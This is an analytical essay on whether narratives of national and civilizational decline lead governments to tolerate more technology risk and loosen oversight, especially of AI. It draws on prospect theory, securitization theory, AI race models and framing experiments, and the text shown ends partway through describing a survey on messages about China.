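# How narratives of national and civilizational decline have affected technology risk and oversight

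## What a decline narrative is, and how it could change oversight

Politicians, officials and company leaders have often argued that their country is falling behind, and many have used the argument to speed up a technology or relax the rules on it. Historians and political scientists study these claims separately from the question of whether any country is actually declining. It is much less clear whether the claims lead governments to accept more danger or to watch the people who run risky programs less closely.

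The Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), released on 5 December 2025, puts a story of civilizational decline next to a complaint about regulation. It states that continental Europe's share of world GDP has fallen from 25 percent in 1990 to 14 percent, "partly owing to national and transnational regulations", and that Europe faces something worse than this economic decline, "the real and more stark prospect of civilizational erasure". A few sentences later, on the same page, it calls for a more self-confident Europe that would give up its "failed focus on regulatory suffocation".

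### Decline, races and competitiveness

A decline narrative is a public account of how a nation or civilization is losing, has lost or will soon lose its standing or vitality. Insiders tell such stories as readily as critics abroad. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, told one about his own continent in a 2024 report on competitiveness. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) summarized his warning as a choice for Europe between reversing course and resigning itself to a "slow agony". A year later, Draghi thought the situation was "even more difficult", according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi reiterates his call for acceleration of investment and simplification*.

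People who agree that Europe is declining may still disagree about why. In *The Real Existential Threat Facing Europe*, the economist Nouriel Roubini responded to the White House by arguing that the danger is economic and technological backwardness, not immigration. Emerson (2026), in *Whose ‘civilisational erasure’*, compared Europe with the United States on the components of Western civilization and found a strong European identity, and therefore no erasure to explain. The GDP figures are also open to argument because they measure Europe's share of world output. That share has shrunk since 1990, but Europe's own output grew, because world output rose by much more than the roughly 80 percent needed to offset the smaller share.

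Declinism is the prominence of decline narratives in political talk, whether or not decline is occurring. This definition follows Ralston (2022), a study of British parliamentary speech. *Make Us Great Again* found that declinism peaked in Britain around 1980, just when the country's relative decline had, on various measures, stopped. Decline narratives have also conflicted with the evidence in the United States, as when John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that intelligence estimates did not support.

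Some writers use "declinism" to mean a mistaken way of talking about decline. History News Network's *Ailing Empires* treats American decline as a fact and uses "declinism" for media elites' rhetoric of false alarm and false hope about it. For studying how talk of decline affects safety rules, a definition without that judgment is better, because a true story could loosen a rule as easily as a false one.

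Race framing presents a technology as a contest that one country must win, and it need not involve decline. In the *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, White House officials described a race for "global dominance" in artificial intelligence, but they expected to win it and looked forward to "a new Golden Age". Race framing becomes a decline narrative when losing is said to mean national decline. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes an example from Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, who said that if America falls behind China on AI, it will "fall behind everywhere", in the economy, the military, science and education.

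A competitiveness argument is the claim that a rule should be relaxed, or a program sped up, because foreign rivals will otherwise take the lead. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors (recounted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). He was defending an industry, and people could agree with him without believing that America was in decline.

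Draghi's report combines the modest argument with the grand one. In passages that the entrepreneur Patrick Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, Draghi counted around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the European Union. He objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to avert possible risks, and gave the EU's AI Act as an example. Across the report, he presents those laws as part of the reason for the slow agony.

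### Risk tolerance and oversight

Risk tolerance is how much chance of harm a government, organization or public accepts for an expected benefit. A decline narrative could raise it, as a toy calculation illustrates. Suppose a faster program would bring a gain of 5 units but might cause an accident with a loss of 100. A minister who weighs only those two figures should accept up to a 5 percent chance of an accident. If the minister comes to believe that going slowly would also lose the nation 10 units of standing, the limit rises to 15 percent because delay now looks more harmful, although the minister is no bolder than before.

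According to Arbel and Tokson, when Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, ordered AI into military systems, he judged the danger of moving too slowly to be greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

Oversight means checks on a technology by people who do not run the program. Oversight and risk tolerance can change independently. A government may knowingly accept more danger and hire more inspectors to monitor it, while another may cut its inspectors, believe it is as cautious as ever, and no longer know how much danger it is accepting.

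The checks apply at different stages. Licensing requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before going ahead. In an independent review, outside experts examine a design or test results, while disclosure rules require the developer to report what it knows. Liability lets injured people sue afterwards, though the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand. Legislators question officials and executives in public hearings. Some organizations also employ safety staff who do not report to the managers of the program they examine.

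Oversight takes many forms, so a government can loosen one check and keep others. For example, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Chinese regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the 2023 draft of their rules for generative AI, which produces text and images, but kept algorithm filings, security assessments and strict content rules.

A check can also formally remain in place but do little. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and speakers described alternative ways of governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Counting only the number of hearings would make those two years look like a time of vigorous scrutiny. Internal staff can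 be just as vulnerable. By Leach's account, Google ousted Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of very large language models.

### Four possible relations

Suppose a government tells a story of decline and a safety check is then removed. The story may have caused the change by persuading officials that waiting was more harmful than they had thought, leading them to give up a check they would otherwise have kept.

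A decline narrative may also justify a change that its backers wanted for other reasons. The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Why Trump’s National Security Strategy is a geoeconomic trap for Europe* reads the strategy in roughly this way. It accepts the White House's diagnosis of Europe's economic decline but doubts the motive, arguing that Washington's support for anti-EU parties is meant to weaken the European Commission before negotiations on trade, technology and regulation. Abiri makes a more general argument about AI, attributing the persistent belief that nations must drop safety rules to win to companies' preference for freedom over accountability and politicians' preference for simple stories. His evidence is mainly public statements, which show that the story is useful to those who tell it, but not that they disbelieve it.

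A decline narrative and a change in oversight may also merely coincide, most plausibly because both have the same cause. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the narrative of an AI race from an actual race, and holds that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety. The actual race may be enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, based on how hostile the competitors are and how far apart their capabilities lie. When hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly close behind, that state will gamble on an unsafe technology to gain an advantage. This result doesn't depend on a decline narrative. Leaders of a real country in that position would probably also give speeches about falling behind, and an observer could easily mistake those speeches for the cause of the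 gamble.

Finally, decline talk may strengthen scrutiny. Ralston's example of a declinist who reached the top of a government is Mikhail Gorbachev, who saw the Soviet Union as stagnant and falling behind its capitalist rivals. Ralston writes that Gorbachev saw the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 as an example of the rot in the system. A leader who sees an accident as a symptom of decline has a reason to want better checks. But Ralston is writing about where declinism comes from, so the example does not establish what happened to Soviet reactor safety. Abiri notes a milder version of the argument in American politics, where Democrats who want to stay ahead of China have defended well-designed AI guardrails as a help to American leadership.

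### How to tell them apart

For all four relations, the question is whether the check would have changed if nobody had told the story of decline. No one can observe that directly, but each relation should leave different evidence.

| Relation | Timing | Private records | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk causes loosening | The proposal to loosen appears after the story takes hold | Former defenders of the check cite the story as their reason for giving way | Similar checks survive where nobody tells the story |
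| Talk justifies loosening | The proposal is older than the story | Backers discuss profit, ideology or convenience, and treat the story as a way to sell the change | The same backers attack checks that have no bearing on foreign rivals |
| The two coincide | No regular order | Officials respond to a rival's actual advance, or to something unrelated | Checks loosen just as much under the same pressure without the story |
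| Talk strengthens scrutiny | New powers, staff or reviews follow the story | Sponsors argue that weak checks are part of the decline | Governments that hear no such story add fewer checks |

It is hardest to tell whether a decline narrative caused a decision or was only used to justify it, because public statements sound the same in both cases. Private records can settle the question, and one episode shows the kind of evidence needed. According to a New Yorker report retold by Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". This example concerns funding rather than safety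 rules, and it rests on one official's judgment.

A justification may still affect the outcome. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. If Sacks is right, some deregulation that companies already wanted would have failed without the narrative. The companies' interests would then explain why the change was proposed, and the narrative would explain why it passed, so a researcher should study the two questions separately.

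Policy reversals can also help show whether a narrative caused a policy. Transformer traces how officials under President Biden used the race with China to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips, while officials under President Trump used it to argue for deregulation. Because the narrative stayed much the same, it cannot by itself explain such different policies. The other measures in a policy package can help too. Arbel and Tokson point out that the AI Action Plan called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Those deletions are hard to derive from a contest with China, which suggests that the plan also served older aims. Cutting red tape for AI developers, on the other hand, is what someone who sincerely feared losing would do.

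Mismatches like the British one are especially useful because they separate talk of decline from actual decline. The common-source explanation becomes much less plausible if checks weaken when declinism is high but the country's measured position is steady, and more plausible if they weaken when a rival really is gaining, whatever politicians say. Collecting only episodes in which a leader warned of decline and a regulator then gave way will make the talk look powerful, so a fair test also needs warnings that changed nothing and rules that were removed without a warning.

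No single kind of evidence can do all of this. Theory suggests mechanisms, and is useful mainly because plausible mechanisms run in both directions. Experiments can isolate the effect of the words by giving a story of decline to randomly chosen people and comparing their choices with everyone else's, but the subjects are rarely regulators and the stakes are rarely real. Counts of political speech show when declinism rose and fell, so researchers can compare it with changes in economic rank or in law. Archives come closest to showing motive because they hold what officials wrote to one another without expecting the public to read it, but they open decades late and describe particular programs. For AI in 2025 and 2026, there are many strategies, executive orders, lobbying submissions and company policies. These show what people claimed and which rules changed, often to the day, but most of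 the private correspondence that could show whether people believed their claims or were using them as a sales pitch is still not public.

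## Theories of why fear of decline might loosen or strengthen scrutiny

A minister who believes that delay will make the nation lose its standing can accept more danger because that belief changes the stakes, even if the minister's willingness to take risks stays the same. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, gives a reason to think that this willingness changes too. In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their current situation or what they expected. Each further step away from that point matters less, so losing a second thousand dollars hurts less than losing the first. A loss also hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

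### Gambling to avoid a loss

In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used 25 graduate students' choices between gambles and sure sums of money to estimate how people value gains and losses. At the median, a gain of x had the value x^0.88, and a loss of x had the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

Suppose officials believe that the nation will certainly lose 10 units of standing if it keeps its present safety rules. A crash program without the rules has an even chance of preventing any loss or losing 21 units. In prospect theory, leaving aside the way people distort probabilities, the sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 10^0.88, or about −17.1. The program has a value of half of −2.25 × 21^0.88, or about −16.4. The officials therefore choose the program, although its expected loss is 10.5 units and the sure loss is only 10.

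If the same officials instead measure from the worst outcome, the loss of 21, keeping the rules becomes a sure gain of 11, which scores about 8.2, and the program becomes an even chance of gaining 21, which scores about 7.3. They therefore keep the rules. The options are the same in both cases, and only the reference point has changed. A decline narrative sets the reference point at the nation's former or expected standing, so every cautious option looks like a loss. Psychologists call such a description a loss frame.

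The figure of 2.25 does not affect the choice in this example, because it multiplies both losses and cancels out, so later, lower estimates would not change the result. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists one of 1.31, from 17 studies of financial lotteries. The reversal comes from the exponent of 0.88, which is close to 1, so the push toward the gamble is modest. The officials would take the even gamble only if its possible loss were below about 22, which makes its expected loss at most about 10 percent larger than the sure one.

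Loss aversion makes people more cautious when their present position is safe. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects typically wanted a possible gain of $202 before they would accept an even chance of losing $100. Someone who thinks the country is doing well should therefore be wary of a risky technology. Fear of decline makes people more willing to accept the risk only if it persuades them that standing still is already a loss.

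Rare disasters complicate the prediction further. People in the 1992 experiment gambled to escape probable losses but paid to avoid improbable ones. The median subject treated a 5 percent chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $8, and a 95 percent chance as equal to a certain loss of only $84. If the crash program instead carried a 5 percent chance of an accident that lost 200 units, and no loss otherwise, its expected loss would be 10, the same as the sure loss. With probabilities taken at face value, the program would score about −11.9, better than the sure loss at −17.1. But under the weighting that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, 5 percent counts as about 11 percent. The program's score would then fall to about −26.6, worse than the sure loss, and the officials would keep their rules.

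Prospect theory predicts that officials who fear decline will gamble on programs that will probably fail, but will be cautious about programs that will probably work but might kill people. Much of the argument over nuclear reactors and advanced AI concerns improbable dangers. Officials who fear decline might still accept those dangers, but prospect theory would explain it only if they had stopped considering the possibility of an accident.

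Scholars dispute whether findings about individuals apply to states. The students chose between sums of money with stated odds, received a flat $25 and lost nothing, whereas ministers rarely know the odds. People within a state also have different reference points. A safety inspector may measure losses from a year without accidents, and a trade official from last year's market share. Carly Wayne, a political scientist who co-wrote an experimental study of the question, disputed the hope that group discussion would cancel out individual biases. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), she thought that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push policy in a hawkish direction.

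That answers one objection but leaves the problem of the reference point. *Pre-Emptive Decline* (Denemark 2021) cites work by Jeffrey Taliaferro that applied prospect theory to global politics and found more coercive diplomacy and more expensive military interventions where leaders faced losses. But a historian who already knows that a government gambled can nearly always find some standard by which it was losing. The explanation is convincing only when documents from before the decision show which standard officials were using.

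### Existential threats and exceptional measures

A story of decline may also change who gets to decide. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In what they call a securitizing move, a speaker claims a right to emergency measures by presenting something valued, such as a state or a national identity, as facing an existential threat, real or not. The issue becomes a matter of security only if an audience accepts the move, and leaders can then break rules that bind them in ordinary politics.

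Most oversight happens through ordinary politics, which takes time. Regulators publish drafts, outsiders comment, legislators hold hearings, and courts hear complaints. Once an audience accepts that the nation's survival is at stake, leaders can treat these steps as obstacles and keep their reasons secret, even if no one believes the technology has become safer.

The White House's warning of "civilizational erasure" in Europe describes an existential threat, the end of a civilization, while an ordinary competitiveness argument does not. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde doubted that economic threats are often existential, because firms in a market economy have to be able to fail and national economies seldom cease to exist. If they are right, talk of lost market share should lead to ordinary loosening of scrutiny, such as shorter reviews, while talk of national death should lead to suspensions and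 exemptions.

Some American officials understood the technique decades before the theory had a name. Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline* (2026) quotes Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who helped shape the postwar security agencies, as saying that "the country was always run by crises" and that someone had to create one if none was evident. In March 1950 a New England congressman told Secretary of State Dean Acheson that he could not sell rearmament "without some domestic crisis", and advised him to create crises himself if Stalin did not provide them. These remarks show that some insiders valued crises as a way to get what they already wanted, but they concern military spending and are not evidence about safety rules.

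The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Thierry Balzacq, a critic within the same field, objected that the original version left the audience's role vague. The audience could be the voters, a congressional committee or the staff of the agency that gives way. If a researcher infers from the emergency measure itself that an audience accepted the threat, the theory becomes impossible to refute, because the removal of any rule would count as proof of acceptance. Acceptance needs separate evidence, such as votes, polls or internal memos.

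Didier Bigo raised the further difficulty that security professionals extend their powers through routine work, without dramatic speeches. A researcher looking for declarations of emergency would miss a case where a safety office lost a third of its inspectors in an ordinary budget.

The theory also does not establish whether scrutiny will loosen or strengthen. Campaigners can name the technology itself as the existential threat and demand a ban or a special inspectorate. A government may then face two claims of emergency at once, one about falling behind and one about the technology, and the theory is little help in predicting which it will accept.

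### Racing teams

Rational calculation alone can lead competitors in a race to neglect safety. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they meant the model to apply also to other technologies that give the winner a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

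If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

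Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

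More enmity between teams always raises the danger. More teams usually do too, although extra teams can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they cannot tell when cutting corners on safety would decide the race.

Talk of decline affects the model through enmity, e, which is how much worse a rival's victory is than one's own, divided by how much worse a disaster is than one's own victory. Chuck Schumer's warning that America would "fall behind everywhere" raises e by making a rival's victory look worse. A speech about how terrible an accident would be lowers it.

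Real decline lowers safety by shrinking the leader's lead over the second team. When all capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety level at that lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6. Halving the lead or doubling the enmity cuts that to 0.3.

Modellers disagree about whether the threat of a worse disaster makes competitors more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' game it does, because losing to a rival becomes less bad by comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors developing artificial general intelligence deploy early however large the shared catastrophe, because the prospect of coming second removes the benefit of waiting. If so, publicizing a technology's dangers will not slow a race among competitors who expect a rival to take the same risk.

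In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, nobody outside the teams checks anything, which limits the model's use for studying oversight. A law that set one safety level for all teams would end the contest over precautions, whereas a law that bound only one team would mostly make that team lose. The competitiveness argument relies on the second case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes, and rejects, the position that a government should avoid rules that slow its own frontier AI developers and should try to slow its competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally, which is another reason to apply it with care. Many accidents mostly hurt the country that has them, which gives that country more reason to inspect.

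The game is also static. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance over time, with a rising risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. A firm can stop for good and keep earning from what it has built. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

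Fudenberg and Koh also model trust between firms, supposing that each suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. In a simplified version where both firms would be better off stopping at once, low trust makes every equilibrium a race to disaster, and intermediate trust allows either that race or stopping. Detecting a rival's stop faster does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn of it quickly may wait for the rival to go first.

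A decline narrative that portrays the rival as relentless directly lowers trust. It also weakens the case for inspectors who could verify that the rival has stopped, since there is little point in verifying something nobody expects. The two models do not conflict about information, because they consider different kinds. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's strength made teams more reckless, while in the 2026 model, knowing that a rival has stopped allows firms to stop as well. Inspectors could in principle report that a rival has stopped without revealing its strength.

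### Declinists as a defense against decline

Fear of decline can also lead people to fix problems. In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (1988), the political scientist Samuel Huntington counted five waves of American declinism since the 1950s. The American Interest's *Same Old Songs* (2009) describes the first four. In the late 1950s, Americans feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in space and in economic output. In the late 1960s, leaders expected the Vietnam War to limit American power while Europe and East Asia rose. The third wave came with the oil embargo of 1973–74, which seemed to begin an era of slow growth. The fourth came at the end of that decade, when the Iranian revolution, a second oil shock and the Soviet military buildup made the outlook seem worse. The fifth peaked in 1988, after large budget and trade deficits, the stock market crash of October 1987 and the success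 of Paul Kennedy's book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*.

Huntington thought alarms about decline were exaggerated but useful. Declinists, he wrote, "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting", because frightened people support efforts they would otherwise refuse. A year later, he called declinism "a warning and a goad to action" in an essay quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Huntington's "Errors of Endism" at Thirty* (2019).

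He was writing about national power, and his argument leaves open whether the action strengthens or weakens oversight. *Same Old Songs* gives Ronald Reagan's early policies, which included less regulation, as a classic illustration of the thesis. Other episodes of renewal brought more checks on business. Tuccille (2024), in *Experts Wonder, Is America Truly in Decline?*, discusses a study by the think tank RAND whose examples include Britain in the 1840s and 1850s and the United States after the 1890s. Reformers in both countries took on working conditions, the environmental harm of industry and political corruption. Much depends on what people blame for decline, since those who blame red tape will want fewer inspectors and those who blame corruption or shoddy work will want more.

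It is very hard to test whether warnings of decline helped. If a country does not decline after a warning, Huntington can credit the warning, and a skeptic can reply that the danger was never there. RAND's researchers conceded that the reforming countries they studied had not yet declined significantly, if at all, and that no one can know how they would have fared without reform. The American Interest's *The Canard of Decline* (2013) calls declinism "impervious to empirical validation", but the same objection applies to the claim that declinism works. Past false alarms also do not prove that the next warning will be wrong.

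Huntington's mechanism depended, in his words, on "the openness of [US] politics and the competitiveness of its economy". An essay in Phenomenal World argues that both were present when he wrote, since the Japanese challenge faded and American manufacturing recovered its profits after 1986, but it doubts that either is present today. The index of manufacturing output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000 but was slightly lower in 2025, and the essay argues that a politics of permanent emergency has led to repression at home and erratic tariffs.

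The essay's point about openness bears on scrutiny because a warning improves a safety system only if critics can publish it and officials can admit mistakes. Its evidence that openness has been lost is a few episodes, with no measure that could be compared with the 1980s. *Huntington's Shift to the Declinist Camp* (El-Din, 2003) argues that Huntington himself lost his earlier confidence and became a declinist after the Cold War, chiefly out of concern about moral decline.

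Denemark reverses the original claim, arguing that fear of decline makes great powers choose policies that hasten it. Leaders with high self-esteem, he writes, respond to a threat to their status with excessive optimism, repeat tactics that have failed and prepare less well. Members of their group censor themselves and demand loyalty from others. An engineer with a safety concern might not raise it in such a group, so the mechanism could weaken scrutiny even if every formal check survived. Denemark dates the process in Britain to the 1850s, using education policy as his case, and also finds it in the contemporary United States.

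Much of his support comes from experiments on individuals, and his historical examples, including Rome, Venice and the Dutch Republic, are powers that fell. Huntington drew on a country that had kept recovering. Each man's cases suit his theory, and a proper comparison would need both frightened countries that recovered and others that did not.

### Caution as the cause of decline

These accounts all describe how fear of decline affects caution. Some economists, investors and engineers argue instead that excessive caution causes societies to stagnate.

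In *English Culture and the Decline of the Industrial Spirit, 1850–1980*, the historian Martin Wiener argued that Britain, the first industrial nation, was never comfortable with industry. He argued that its elites came to value preservation and gentility, which discouraged a "wholehearted pursuit of economic growth". *American Culture and the Decline of the Digital Spirit*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors faster innovation, applies the thesis to the present. It treats hostility to AI among educated Americans as one of two major threats to the country's prosperity and power, alongside China's industrial strategy. It notes that Britain still led the world in manufacturing in the 1880s and 1890s, when the attitudes Wiener blamed were already well established.

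The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that American growth had slowed because the country had used up its easy gains, and in *The Complacent Class* (2017) that Americans had also grown averse to change. The investor Peter Thiel has long contrasted rapid progress in software with slow progress in the physical world, and blames much of the difference on regulation. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall links the slowdown to American energy use per person, which grew for generations and flattened in the 1970s. He blames a culture hostile to energy and the rules that followed from it, above all for nuclear power.

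The strongest argument for loosening scrutiny to avoid decline accepts that each new review, judged alone, may prevent more harm than it causes. But regulators get blamed for approving too much and seldom for approving too little, because accident victims are visible and nobody can name the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have saved. Lost growth also compounds. A country that grows at 2 percent a year for 50 years ends up about 64 percent richer than one that grows at 1 percent. Wealth pays for hospitals, sturdier buildings and cleaner power, so a society that avoided every small danger could end up less safe as well as poorer. And if decline is hard to reverse, it may be too late to act by the time there is clear proof that overcaution has done harm.

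If regulation causes economic decline, growth should slow after rules tighten, especially in the industries they cover. Similar countries should diverge when one of them regulates more heavily. Removing a check should bring back investment without a matching rise in accidents, and records of abandoned projects should show that they ended because of approval costs rather than weak demand or technical failure.

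There is some evidence that lightly regulated fields have slowed too, which would count against the argument that regulation caused the slowdown. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Safety regulators had little to do with that increase. The finding supports Cowen's first explanation, the exhaustion of easy gains, over Thiel's.

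The historian W. D. Rubinstein disputed Wiener's thesis, arguing that Britain's strength had always lain more in commerce and finance than in factories, and that its culture was no more hostile to business than those of its rivals. Wiener's book appeared in 1981, close to the peak in British declinism that Ralston found did not match the country's measured position.

ITIF's essay does not measure how much hostile opinion has slowed American technology, and it acknowledges that the United States still leads in digital industries. ITIF could reply that culture acts after a delay, as it supposedly did in Britain, but if the delay is several decades, the claim could not be tested in time to guide current policy.

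A fair test must also separate delay from oversight. A regulator can take ten years to decide and learn little, or decide in six months and then inspect every site. Someone who fully accepts the stagnation argument could still want more inspectors, provided they worked faster. Supporters of the argument often count pages of regulation, but page counts don't distinguish a slow approval from a thorough one.

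## Experiments and surveys on loss, decline and race framing

Experimenters have studied loss frames thoroughly but have given much less attention to the belief that one's nation is declining. No experiment seems to test directly whether this belief changes support for safety rules on a technology. The nearest studies concern lost status, a threatened group, a race game and messages about China.

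### Loss frames, from students to politicians

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked students to choose between two programs against an "Asian disease" that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first program. Another 155 students read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the first program.

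The reversal has been replicated, but it is usually smaller than it was in 1981. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in a study of 36 samples and more than 6,000 people and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. An effect of that size would mean, for example, that 63 percent chose the sure program under one wording and 37 percent under the other. In Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risk, the average effect was only about 0.3, with large differences between designs. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the money gambles from the 1979 paper on prospect theory with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found mostly the same pattern, with weaker effects.

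Part of the effect may come from incomplete wording. David Mandel showed in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the sure program better than the gamble. When he wrote "exactly 200", the reversal disappeared. This caveat matters less for politics, because politicians who warn of decline rarely spell out both the losses and the gains.

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer et al., 2018) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on a set of decision tasks. The wording of the tasks strongly affected how much risk the politicians took. They were also more attached than citizens to whichever policy was labelled the status quo, and more willing to keep funding a failing project. Attachment to the status quo should help preserve an existing safety rule, while reluctance to abandon a project should help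 keep a rushed program going. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 meta-analysis covered 162 treatments tested on both elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between the two. So it is reasonable to treat experiments on citizens as some evidence about officials.

### Making people feel that their nation or group is declining

Unlike a loss frame, a decline narrative also makes a claim about the future, and a few experiments come closer to that.

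Jonathan Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) studied political and military leaders attending an executive program at Harvard. Leaders who feared losing status were more likely to put further money into a failing investment, though a sense of power weakened the effect. The study concerned personal rather than national status, but its participants had experience of command, unlike those in most studies.

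Psychologists use the term collective angst for worry about whether one's group will survive. In 2010, Michael Wohl and colleagues found that people, including French Canadians, who thought about the possible extinction of their group felt more of this worry and more desire to strengthen the group. In a 2013 study of Jewish Israelis by Eran Halperin and colleagues, collective angst predicted willingness to compromise with the Palestinians, so a threat to the group doesn't always push people toward riskier or more aggressive policies.

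Belief that society is breaking down seems to make people more tolerant of leaders who break rules. Sprong and colleagues (2019) surveyed 6,112 people in 28 countries and ran two experiments, with 96 and 296 people. Higher economic inequality increased the wish for a strong leader who would challenge democratic values, and the perception that society was breaking down accounted for much of the link. Such a leader would presumably be less tolerant of inspectors, but the researchers didn't ask about this. The experiments also varied inequality rather than decline.

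The nearest evidence on technology comes from survey experiments in Singer (2024), *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford thesis on British, Taiwanese and Israeli opinion. People became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition with an adversary. The result doesn't settle whether competition also weakens support for safety rules, because someone might pay higher prices to beat a rival and still refuse to accept more accidents.

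### Falling behind in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses data from 338 online participants who played a race for money in pairs, as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings, and that chance was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

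The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients imply that being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

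The opponent's last move was a much more consistent predictor. When the race was level, players who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this is an association, because each choice depends on everything that came before it.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be reckless that real competitors who are behind may not have. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher Unsafe payments at no risk. A real company or government that comes second can still have an accident. The players also heard no story about their nation, so the result concerns actual position in a race, not talk of decline.

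### Messages about China

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*) randomly varied what people read about a national race. Some read a short article in which a national security official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that an AI arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk, or a similar warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for all humanity. A control group read no article.

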